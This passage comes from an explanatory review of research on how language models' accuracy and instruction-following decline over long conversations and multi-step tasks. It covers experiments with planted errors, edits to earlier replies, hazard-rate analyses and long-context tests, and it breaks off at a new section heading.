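Reinforcement learning has no expert policy to compare the model with, so ε and D² have no clear meaning, and neither the T²ε bound nor Foster and colleagues' guarantee applies to this stage. The bounds are relevant to the finished assistant only to the extent that it keeps behaviour it learned by imitation.

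Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, but it may not train it on long conversations of its own. If the training procedure supplies the earlier turns and scores only the next reply, the model is never trained to handle the consequences of what it wrote ten turns earlier. Companies mostly don't disclose how much of their reinforcement learning uses single replies, so outsiders can only guess how well it prepares a particular assistant for turn 60.

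Developers often train one model with reinforcement learning and then train another to copy it, so the second model again has an expert to learn from. Sriraman and colleagues point out that the teacher and the student may have the same architecture, in which case the student can represent the teacher and misspecification is not the problem. They suggest that the teacher's occasional mistakes could explain why training on its recorded outputs still works less well than having it assess the student's own attempts.

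## Do a model's own earlier mistakes cause the later ones?

GPT-5's wrong answers to patients came in clusters, either because one mistake led to the next or because some patients' problems were harder. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by editing the model's earlier replies, keeping the user's messages the same, and seeing what the model writes next.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

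*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up the word's number and adds it to a running sum. If the sum is 40 and the new word's number is −15, the correct reply is 25.

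A turn counts as correct if the sum has changed by the right amount since the previous reply, even if that reply was wrong. For example, if the model outputs 30 instead of 25 and the next word is worth 5, then 35 counts as correct. Since an earlier error doesn't by itself make later turns count as wrong, a fall in accuracy means that the model is making new errors more often.

The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

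To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share would be wrong. Even when every earlier reply was right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the longer context lowered accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier replies were wrong. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model errs more often because its context contains its own earlier errors.

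Larger models were less affected by length but not by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the share of errors rose.

This doesn't look much like the compounding error of imitation theory, in which a mistake takes the learner into an unfamiliar situation, because one would expect larger models to handle unfamiliar situations better. Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that models produce the most likely continuation, and that a record full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. A model that perfectly imitated a mix of careful and careless writers would also make more mistakes after a first one, but its average error rate wouldn't rise over the course of the text. However, a model that makes a mistake because its arithmetic is weak,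 and then continues as a careless writer would, can get worse with each mistake.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) studied models that read wrong answers before replying. It found that accuracy with a clean context was a poor guide to accuracy after mistakes. The ε in the quadratic bound reflects only accuracy with a clean context. The paper also reports that wrong answers could mislead even models that had been confident at first.

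Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of earlier answers that were wrong, even when all of them were. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern, and the software removes old reasoning from the context, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A model can ignore its earlier answers when computing a sum, because the user's messages contain everything it needs, but not when revising a draft it wrote. The result also comes from a single family of models.

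Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They estimated that it appeared in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures depend on the researchers' own reading of the records and don't cover successful attempts.

### Building on a wrong answer

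A mistake can also last because the model builds on it correctly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, on a 400-step ledger. At each step the model read a new record and replied with one line that included a running count of the records. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps.

In another experiment, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's own replies, at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number without correcting it. When every later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within one or two steps.

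Under the scoring rule for the running sum, the model would have made no new mistakes, because each count was one more than the last. But a user would see a wrong number on every line. Similarly, in Kääriäinen's example with the letters A and B, one mistake makes the rest of the sequence wrong.

The planted error explains why a wrong count persists, but not how a model first miscounts. Irrelevant text was enough to cause the first miscount. When Serval put a block of it before every message, the model miscounted in all 20 runs on each of two machines and rarely recovered. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong count.

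The ledger also shows a decline that the model's earlier mistakes cannot explain. The model had to say when a record's code had appeared before, and it made more errors at this after step 200. When Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, the error rate still rose, from about 0.1 per cent to 1.3 per cent on one machine and 1.2 per cent on the other. Each of the later rates is based on only five errors. The task had also become harder, since some later repeats came 150 or 300 steps after the original.

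Whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones can depend on its prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models write radio messages and compared two histories, one with the model's own earlier messages and one with the real messages. Averaged over all the prompts, the real history did not significantly improve the main measure of overlap with the real messages. But under one overloaded prompt, the models began replying with bare acknowledgements, and each acknowledgement made the next more likely. Using the real history prevented this.

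The real history also encouraged a new kind of mistake, so even a history without errors can lead a model to make some. After reading messages in which a controller had reported the wind, the models reported the wind too, but made up the figures.

### Replacing every earlier reply

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* applied edits of this kind to finished conversations in which the user had given the instruction in pieces. The researchers replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write the last reply again.

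Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the edit raised the average score by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577, but its effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling functions in other software and fell by 0.133 on writing code. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, improved. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

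Deleting replies removes good work as well as mistakes. A partly finished program, for example, may be useful when the user adds another requirement. The gain of 0.027 therefore reflects both the benefit of removing mistakes and any harm from losing good work. Correcting the mistakes and leaving everything else in place might have helped more.

"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain could have come from the shorter context. To check this, the researchers repeated the word until it matched the original reply's word count. In 264 conversations, the single word raised the score by 0.069 and the repeated word by 0.068, so the gain seems to have come from changing the replies' content rather than their length. The lengths match only approximately, because models process text as tokens rather than words. The repeated word is also an unusual reply for an assistant to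 give.

Earlier replies can do more harm when the model guesses before it has all the facts. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify things in a video from clues given one at a time. A clue might be that the object collides with something blue. The models could see the same frames throughout. Deleting a model's earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points.

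The researchers also replaced the earlier replies with a consistent wrong guess. This lowered accuracy by 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2.2 for GPT-4.1, so these two models differ greatly in how readily they abandon a wrong answer.

Another test suggests that the guesses do harm by making the models' final answers depend less on the video. Suresh and colleagues greyed out either the frames that contained the evidence or an equal number of other frames. When models received all the clues at once, losing the evidence lowered scores by 15.0 points more than losing the other frames. The difference was only 5.7 points when the clues came over several turns, but it rose to 13.7 when the researchers deleted the models' earlier replies.

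Neutral replies can themselves cause errors. Replacing earlier replies with "Noted." helped four of the six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B's score fell from 20.8 to 7.9 per cent. In 2,126 of 3,218 cases it copied "Noted." as its final answer. The effect of "Acknowledged" may also include some harm from the placeholder.

In ordinary chats, earlier replies seem to matter less on average. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the assistant's earlier replies in real conversations with a placeholder. Another model judged the resulting answers to be modestly worse than those generated with the full history. When the earlier replies came from the tested model instead of the original chat, its answers were often about equally good with or without them.

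Individual replies still caused errors. In one conversation, the model had written code for a method of grouping data, and the user later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old code, and that setting caused a bug. The bug disappeared when the researchers removed the old reply.

### Replacing one reply at a time

Editing the whole history doesn't show which reply caused the later mistakes. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* therefore also replaced single replies. After each replacement, it replayed the user's later messages and had the model write new replies to them.

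They did this in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole instruction at once. In 151 of these, or 63.7 per cent, at least one replacement improved the final score. In an average conversation, 31.5 per cent of the replacements helped, 57.6 per cent changed nothing and 10.8 per cent made the result worse.

Repeated attempts alone could produce a figure close to 63.7 per cent, even if the edits did nothing. The model had already shown that it could do these tasks, so a second attempt would sometimes succeed. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, which gave it about six chances to improve. If generating the later replies again fixes a failure 15 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of six independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62 per cent.

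To deal with this problem, the researchers ran an unedited-replay control on 40 of the conversations, all with Qwen3-14B. They kept the original reply but still had the model write all the later ones again. The edit raised the score by 0.085 more than the replay alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Out of 219 comparisons, 57 favoured the edit, 35 favoured the original and 127 showed no difference. Some early replies therefore contributed to the failures, at least for this fairly small model.

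Even with this control, results from selected failures don't apply to conversations in general. Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 over an unedited replay, compared with 0.027 across all 2,973 conversations. The choice of model may explain part of this difference, but selection probably explains much of it, because an edit can't improve the score of a conversation that already ended in a correct answer and may lower it. The selected cases can show how often an early reply contributed to a failure, but not how often early replies make conversations fail.

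All these edits also keep the user's later messages fixed. A real user might have noticed the original mistake, or asked something different after reading a better reply.

### Mistakes that outlast the text

Deleting a mistake from the context does not undo what it has already caused. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that act through software, for example by filling in a weekly plan of meals and venues. They saved 319 situations in which a model had entered a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from them.

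In one version, they rewrote the history so that the earlier model appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The share of the next few entries that ended up correct fell from 50 to 44 per cent. In another version, they left the mistake visible and added a note that identified it and gave the right value. With this note, 66 per cent of the entries ended up correct, compared with 51 per cent after a note with no useful information.

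A record of a mistake can help the model see what needs repair. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the sum existed only in the text, so correcting the text removed the whole problem. But if a user has already paid the wrong rent, correcting the history would only hide the mistake.

### The older dispute over exposure bias

Researchers were arguing about accumulating errors before chat assistants became common. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained language models on Wikipedia and gave them openings of different lengths to continue. Apart from a short prompt, the opening came either from a real article or from the model itself. The researchers scored the next 20 words and calculated

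ratio = quality after real text / quality after the model's own text

If errors accumulated, the ratio should be above 1 and grow as the opening gets longer. It was never more than about 1.01 for openings of 20 to 60 words, and it did not clearly grow. Human raters also gave similar scores in both cases, averaging 3.61 on a scale from 0 to 5 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own text.

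The models also recovered from deliberate damage to the opening. Replacing 30 per cent of its words with random ones lowered quality by about 10 per cent. When its words were shuffled instead, quality improved again as the model kept writing.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, when they found that GPT-2's errors did accumulate. They objected that earlier studies, including this one, had relied on an informal definition of exposure bias. But the two groups also measured different things:

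- **What counted as an error.** The main score used by He and colleagues compared short runs of words with those in a large pool of Wikipedia text. A passage could score well even if it contradicted its own opening. Arora and colleagues compared the model's probability for each next token with an expert model's probability, and added up the differences.
- **Length.** The openings in the main 2019 tests had at most 60 words, while the 2022 texts ran to 512 tokens. A slow accumulation could be invisible in the shorter texts.
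- **Choice of words.** In 2019 the models picked words at random according to their probabilities. In 2022 the excess error depended heavily on this choice. It was 25 per cent with extra randomness and 70 per cent with a search for the most likely text, which tends to produce repetition.

He and colleagues ran a second test that compared probabilities, with a larger model as the expert, and the ratio was still only about 1.01 to 1.03. But their measure of difference had an upper limit. The measure Arora and colleagues used has none, so a few tokens that are likely under the expert but almost impossible under the model can increase it greatly. Arora and colleagues' expert was also a neural network, and its probabilities may be unreliable when GPT-2 repeats the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

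Both results can be correct, since a model may continue its own text fluently for a few dozen words and still move away from the expert over several hundred. Neither study settles what happens in a conversation, because returning to good prose after a shuffled sentence is a different skill from noticing a wrong number in a fluent one.

### How much of the decline the edits remove

The table shows the decline in each kind of task and how much of it disappeared when researchers changed the earlier replies. With split instructions, the five models scored 0.186 lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once, and changing those replies recovered 0.027 of that. For the video task, the range covers the four models for which Suresh and colleagues made the full comparison.

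| Kind of task | What replaced the earlier replies | Share of the decline removed |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum, largest models | Correct replies | Nearly all |
| Clues about a video | Nothing | 25 to 75 per cent |
| Instructions in pieces | "Acknowledged" | About 15 per cent |
| Patients' follow-up questions, GPT-5 | Doctors' answers | None |

Only the running-sum task separates the effect of mistakes from the effect of everything else in a reply, so the shares for the other tasks are rough guides. Still, the differences between tasks make sense. A model's own mistakes matter most when each answer starts from the previous one, or when the model commits to a guess before it has the facts. They matter less when the user's messages contain the information the model needs and the model uses it.

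These experiments mostly score answers to tasks, so they do not measure how much a model's own mistakes contribute to changes in persona or safety. Those changes can also occur without earlier mistakes.

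## Does the decline have the shape that compounding predicts?

Editing a model's earlier replies directly tests whether its mistakes cause later ones, but few studies do it. The shape of the decline is a rougher test, but it requires only a score for each turn. The error rate should stay flat if mistakes do no lasting harm, climb steadily if the model never recovers from them, and rise early and then level off if it sometimes recovers. Researchers have found all three shapes and a few others, and most of these shapes have more than one possible cause.

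### Scores at every turn

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models answer 50 everyday questions in a row while obeying a rule, such as never using pronouns. The share of replies that obeyed the rule fell throughout the conversation and was on average 26 per cent lower at the last turn than at the first. This looks like the steady rise in errors that compounding predicts.

In another version, the user replaced the rule every ten turns. Obedience returned to its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41. The length of the conversation can't explain the decline by itself, because a new rule would then be harder to follow at turn 41 than at turn 1. Between replacements, the rule gets further away and replies that break it accumulate, so the model may be copying its own rule-breaking, which would be compounding, or it may be giving less weight to an old instruction.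 Obedience also tended to fall faster after a replacement than at the start, so the earlier conversation still had some effect.

Scores also decline steadily when each turn builds on the last. In *ChartEditBench* (2026), models edit a chart over five turns. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 2.46 to 1.97, and the much smaller InternVL3-1B's fell from 1.62 to 1.09. *ChartEditBench* concludes that errors accumulate more severely in weaker models, which is true in percentage terms, but the two models lost almost the same number of points.

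Coding sessions suggest that models can recover. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that the odds of following an instruction fell by about 5.6 per cent with each function the assistant wrote, or 44 per cent over ten functions. The decline was uneven. In sessions with an early omission, the assistant still followed the instruction 55 per cent of the time afterwards, whereas a model that never recovered would not have followed it again.

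In most of the customer-service scenarios in *SAGE* (2026), scores peaked at turn 5 and were clearly lower by turn 15. None of the three candidates predicts this shape. Scores rise early because at turn 1 the assistant doesn't yet have the order number or the details of the complaint. Such a gain could also hide an early rise in mistakes in other studies.

The shape can depend on what researchers measure. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), seven models revised research proposals that had to stay within fixed limits, while the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. Compliance with the limits levelled off after turn 2, but the proposals kept getting more complicated. The models could still restate the limits almost perfectly when asked, so they had not lost the information.

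### A plateau with a restoring force

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift usually settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They compared three small or medium-sized open models with GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. At each turn, both models read the same conversation, and the researchers measured how far apart their predictions for the next tokens were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

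D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. D is 0 if the two models' probabilities are identical, and has no upper limit. If the tested model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5, D is about 0.37.

In one task, the models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the other, they played customers who were shopping or booking flights. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated within a band but did not keep growing.

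Dongre and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The function g gives the systematic change from one turn to the next, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when the divergence D is high, it acts as a restoring force, pulling D back down. The function was estimated by fitting a straight line, a + bD_t, to the change in divergence at each turn. The divergence should then settle at −a/b. For example, if a is 6 and b is −0.5, the equilibrium is 12, and a divergence of 20 would fall to 16, then 14, then 13.

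Reminding the simulated customers of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. Another model rated how well they kept to those goals, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. With reminders, the fitted equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

These fits are weak evidence for a restoring force. If b is −1, D_t cancels out of the equation, and the next divergence is a constant plus noise. The fitted slopes for Llama 3.1 70B were −1.05 and −1.01, so its divergence at one turn seems to have been almost unrelated to its divergence at the next, as it would be if the rate were flat with random variation. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that any departure from the equilibrium would switch sides and grow by 44 per cent each turn, so the divergence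 would never settle.

The measure can also miss accumulated mistakes, because GPT-4.1 is given the same conversation as the tested model. If a simulated customer agrees to the wrong flight at turn 3 and both models carry on with that booking, the divergence can be small even though the conversation no longer serves its goal. The divergence therefore resembles the error rate ε′ in the second bound of Ross and colleagues, which is how often the learner departs from the expert in situations the learner itself has reached. A constant ε′ doesn't show how much harm the earlier departures have done.

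### How high is the plateau?

Even a real plateau does not rule out compounding. If models never recover, the error rate must level off once nearly every conversation is off track, because there are hardly any left to go wrong. The height of the plateau can help distinguish this saturated compounding from recovery.

Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of turns wrong while it is on track and 60 per cent wrong while it is off track. If a share s of conversations is off track, the overall error rate is

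0.02(1 − s) + 0.60s

If compounding has saturated, s is close to 1 and the plateau is close to 60 per cent. If the plateau is at 20 per cent, s is only 0.31. In that case, either conversations return to the track about as often as they leave it, or about a third of them go wrong permanently and the rest are too easy for the assistant to fail.

This test requires a model's error rate once it is off track, which researchers could estimate by planting mistakes and scoring the turns that follow. Dongre and colleagues did not measure this rate, and their divergence measure has no maximum to compare with the plateau. Scores in *ToolTurns* and *ThReadMed-QA* levelled off well above zero, so those models had not failed completely, but their off-track error rates may also be well below 100 per cent.

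### Tasks with more steps

Another approach is to give models tasks of different lengths and record how often they complete the whole task. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models and tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. In one task, the model keeps track of several account balances; in another, it applies a series of edits to a short string. For these tasks, and a third in which the model tracks a variable, Mittal compared three arrangements:

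- **Natural:** one instruction arrives per turn and the model sees the full history.
- **Compressed:** the instructions arrive in the same way, but the model sees only recent history and a short record of the current state.
- **Padded:** all the instructions arrive in a single turn.

| Arrangement | Change in log odds of success when steps double | Odds at 32 steps, as a share of odds at 2 steps |
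|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 17% |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 6% |
| Padded | −0.40 | 20% |

The last column follows from the fitted slopes, since going from 2 steps to 32 takes four doublings. The natural and padded slopes do not differ significantly, so spreading the instructions over several turns did not make success fall faster. The compressed slope is significantly steeper. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context.

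The padded result supports part of this conclusion, but the compressed one is hard to interpret. Cutting the history shortens the context but also removes the model's record of its own work, as Mittal notes, and the harm from losing that record could outweigh any benefit from the shorter text. In the other two arrangements, longer tasks have both more steps and more text. A better test would add irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps and all the useful information the same.

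Mittal also found that success usually fell geometrically, as r^H for a task of H steps that each succeed with probability r. This curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But r^H is LeCun's formula in another form, with r the same at every step, so the decline is not evidence of drift.

Some of the results are not geometric. In a fourth task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 steps and 87 per cent of the time with 8. A constant r would give about 76 per cent with 16 steps, but its success rate was only 13 per cent.

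Within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal takes this as evidence of a rising hazard, but the hazard is the chance of a first mistake, and the accuracy figures also include steps after one. If a wrong balance stays wrong, accuracy falls even with a constant hazard. With the same constant hazard in every run and no recovery, accuracy would fall from 0.58 in the first third to about 0.05 in the last. Since the actual drop was much smaller, either models often recovered, though Mittal says they rarely did, or some runs were much easier than others.

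Mittal's projections for longer tasks also point to a mixture. Mittal projects 42 per cent success for 8 steps and 24 per cent for 100, based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61⁸ is only 2 per cent. No single value of r can produce both projections, since a value high enough to give 42 per cent at 8 steps would give almost zero at 100. An average over combinations that nearly always succeed and others that nearly always fail could produce both.

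### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model for longer work. The research organisation METR had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and tested how often AI systems completed them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive material:

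S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If h is an hour, the predicted success rate is 71 per cent for half-hour tasks and 25 per cent for two-hour tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes. The formula therefore predicts an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes.

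Ord explains this by treating a long task as a series of smaller ones, where failing any of them means failing the whole task. He took the good fit as a sign that AI systems were poor at recovering from mistakes. A constant hazard is compatible with compounding, since the simplest case of compounding without recovery also has a constant hazard.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

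S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises over time if k is greater than 1 and falls if k is less. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24 per cent each time the elapsed time doubles. A system with a one-hour half-life would then complete 35 per cent of two-hour tasks, compared with 25 per cent under a constant hazard, but 84 per cent of six-minute tasks, compared with 93 per cent.

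METR's curve compares different tasks, which can differ in difficulty as well as length, so it may not show how the hazard changes within each task. If the hazard did fall within each task, a system that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. That would count against any explanation in which a model becomes less reliable as it works for longer.

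### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.2. The hard tasks fail quickly, so the tasks still going are increasingly the easy ones.

| Steps completed | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Average hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 0.059 |
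| 10 | 90% | 11% | 0.030 |
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 0.013 |

The average hazard falls by more than two thirds in ten steps, even though no task has become safer. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that if tasks differ by a constant multiple in their hazards, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that k within each task is at least 0.6. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and the fitted curve still gave a k of 0.53.

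The same problem arises in conversations that end at the first failure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, challenged nine models up to eight times after a correct answer and recorded when each model first gave a wrong one. They found that conversations in which the user's messages had changed a lot in total were less likely to fail, and concluded that models adapt to gradual change. But the total grows with every turn, so only conversations that have already lasted several turns without a failure can have a large total, and those may be the ones with easier questions.

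The effect does not distort an error rate that includes every conversation at every turn. In *SEQUOR*, each conversation continued for all 50 turns even if the model broke the rule, so the difficult ones did not drop out.

### What would show the curve within one conversation

One run of a conversation gives only a right or wrong answer at each turn, so researchers have to repeat the same conversation many times to estimate the error rate at each turn. Repetition also shows whether the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. In the example above, a randomly chosen task has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. If all tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both survive 26 per cent of the time. With the mixture, both survive 41 per cent of the time, because an easy task usually survives twice and a hard one usually fails twice.

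Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, it seemed to rise. This conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's experiments show that this can be false.

In those experiments, a model calculated a chain of numbers, each from the one before. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 numbers right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. The main reason seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points.

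To find the curve within a conversation, researchers therefore have to score the early turns separately, as well as recording whether the whole conversation succeeded. When Zhao did this for the number chains, the hazard rose within at least some of the longer tasks. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting all 48 numbers right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's success rate on all 48 was about 50 to 63 percentage points below that square. The analysis stops at the first wrong number, so earlier wrong numbers in the answer can't have caused the rise, though a slip in the model's preceding reasoning might have.

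Many repeated runs can reveal differences between models that an average would hide. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, a model could take one marshmallow and stop, or keep waiting for two. The hazard of giving in, meaning the chance that a model gave in at a step if it had waited until then, was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and high both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B. These curves combine runs with different instructions. The odds of giving in at a given step were more than eight times as high for models told to act as children as for those told to act as adults, so each role needs its own curve.

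Each run also ended when the model gave in, so the late rise for Llama 3.1 8B can't come from an earlier failure in the same run. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a model would recover. To measure recovery, researchers have to let the conversation continue after a mistake and keep the later requests equally hard.

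## What else makes an assistant drift?

Compounding error starts with a mistake by the model, so it can't explain drift in a conversation where the model has made none. *ContextEcho* and *DelusionEval* found drift in models reading conversations they had not written. The main alternatives are the length of the text, what the conversation implies about the assistant's character, the user's influence, and patterns a model tends to fall into on any topic. Several may operate in the same conversation, so each needs a test that separates it from compounding.

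### Less attention to the system prompt

When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Engineers call this mechanism attention. A token with a large weight has more influence on what comes next. Li and colleagues measured the system prompt's share of the total:

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_s

Here s is the number of tokens in the system prompt, and each α is the attention weight on one of them when the model has reached position t. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would receive 20 per cent of it after 1,000 tokens and 5 per cent after 4,000. Each new token would reduce this share slightly, whether the user or the assistant wrote it.

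In 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, the share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. Li and colleagues show this for a single attention head, one of the many parts of the network that assign these weights, so the pattern may not hold throughout the model.

They suggest that the drops come from the user's text. We can picture the model's activations for each token as an arrow. Using a simplified model, they proved that the arrows for the assistant's own words stay within the narrow range of directions that the system prompt occupies, while a user's words can add new directions. (The proof assumes that the network's layers keep arrows within that range, which is already most of the conclusion.)

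If this is right, the user's words weaken the system prompt and the assistant's own words do almost no harm. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with perfect ones of the same length should then make little difference. If the drift comes from compounding error instead, the same replacement should reduce it a lot.

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, their measurements show only that attention decay and instruction drift occur together. When they artificially increased the system prompt's share of attention, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed the prompt's instructions better. This is some evidence that attention matters, but the extra attention might have compensated for drift that had a different cause.

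### Longer input, worse answers

Models can also become less accurate at using the information in an input when the input is long. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this with 35 open-weight models. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer and no language model had written the documents. Some questions were about one document, some required combining several, and others were about people or things that did not exist.

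When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across the 26 models tested at both lengths. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Eleven models were also tested at 200,000 tokens, where their accuracy was on average 23.9 points lower than at 32,000. GLM 4.6 scored 93.3 per cent at 32,000 tokens, 85.8 per cent at 128,000 and 37.7 per cent at 200,000, where it invented answers to 72 per cent of the questions about things that did not exist.

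The longer inputs contained more documents, which made some questions harder, such as those that required counting something across all of them. As inputs grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93.1 to 60.7 per cent on questions that combined documents, but only from 92.9 to 81.7 per cent on questions about a single document. The smaller drop is the better measure of the effect of length, although the longer inputs also gave the model a larger number of similar documents to confuse.

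Most chats are much shorter than this, and the best models in Roig's test still scored over 95 per cent at 32,000 tokens. Instruction drift appeared within eight turns in LLaMA2, and Laban and Hayashi found that models became much less reliable as soon as they split an instruction in two. The decline that Roig measured therefore seems more relevant to long coding sessions, or to chats with many attached documents.

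Building a website over several turns can produce contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), models built websites for a simulated user who asked for new features or design changes in each of ten turns. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 42.0 per cent of the tests with a limit of 30,000 tokens, 44.6 per cent with 20,000 and 47.8 per cent with 10,000. When it received all the requests in one message, it passed 76.1 per cent.

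These are limits on the context according to the paper's text, but limits on the model's output according to its table caption. Either kind would leave the model less text to read in later turns. The tightest limit recovered only about a sixth of the gap between the two ways of giving the requests. This comparison used only 12 conversations, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long contexts much better, but they also overwrote features they had built correctly in earlier turns. By the end, GPT-4o had lost 21.4 per cent of its earlier successes. Those features had been working, so the loss didn't require an earlier mistake. Wu and colleagues distinguish this forgetting from the effect of length.

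Researchers can isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant text and leaving everything else the same. Compounding error predicts no change, because the added text contains no mistakes by the model. The results so far are mixed. Irrelevant text made Qwen3-8B miscount in Serval's ledger, but twenty turns of routine confirmations did not reduce the models' accuracy in Neergaard and colleagues' study.

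### The conversation as evidence about character

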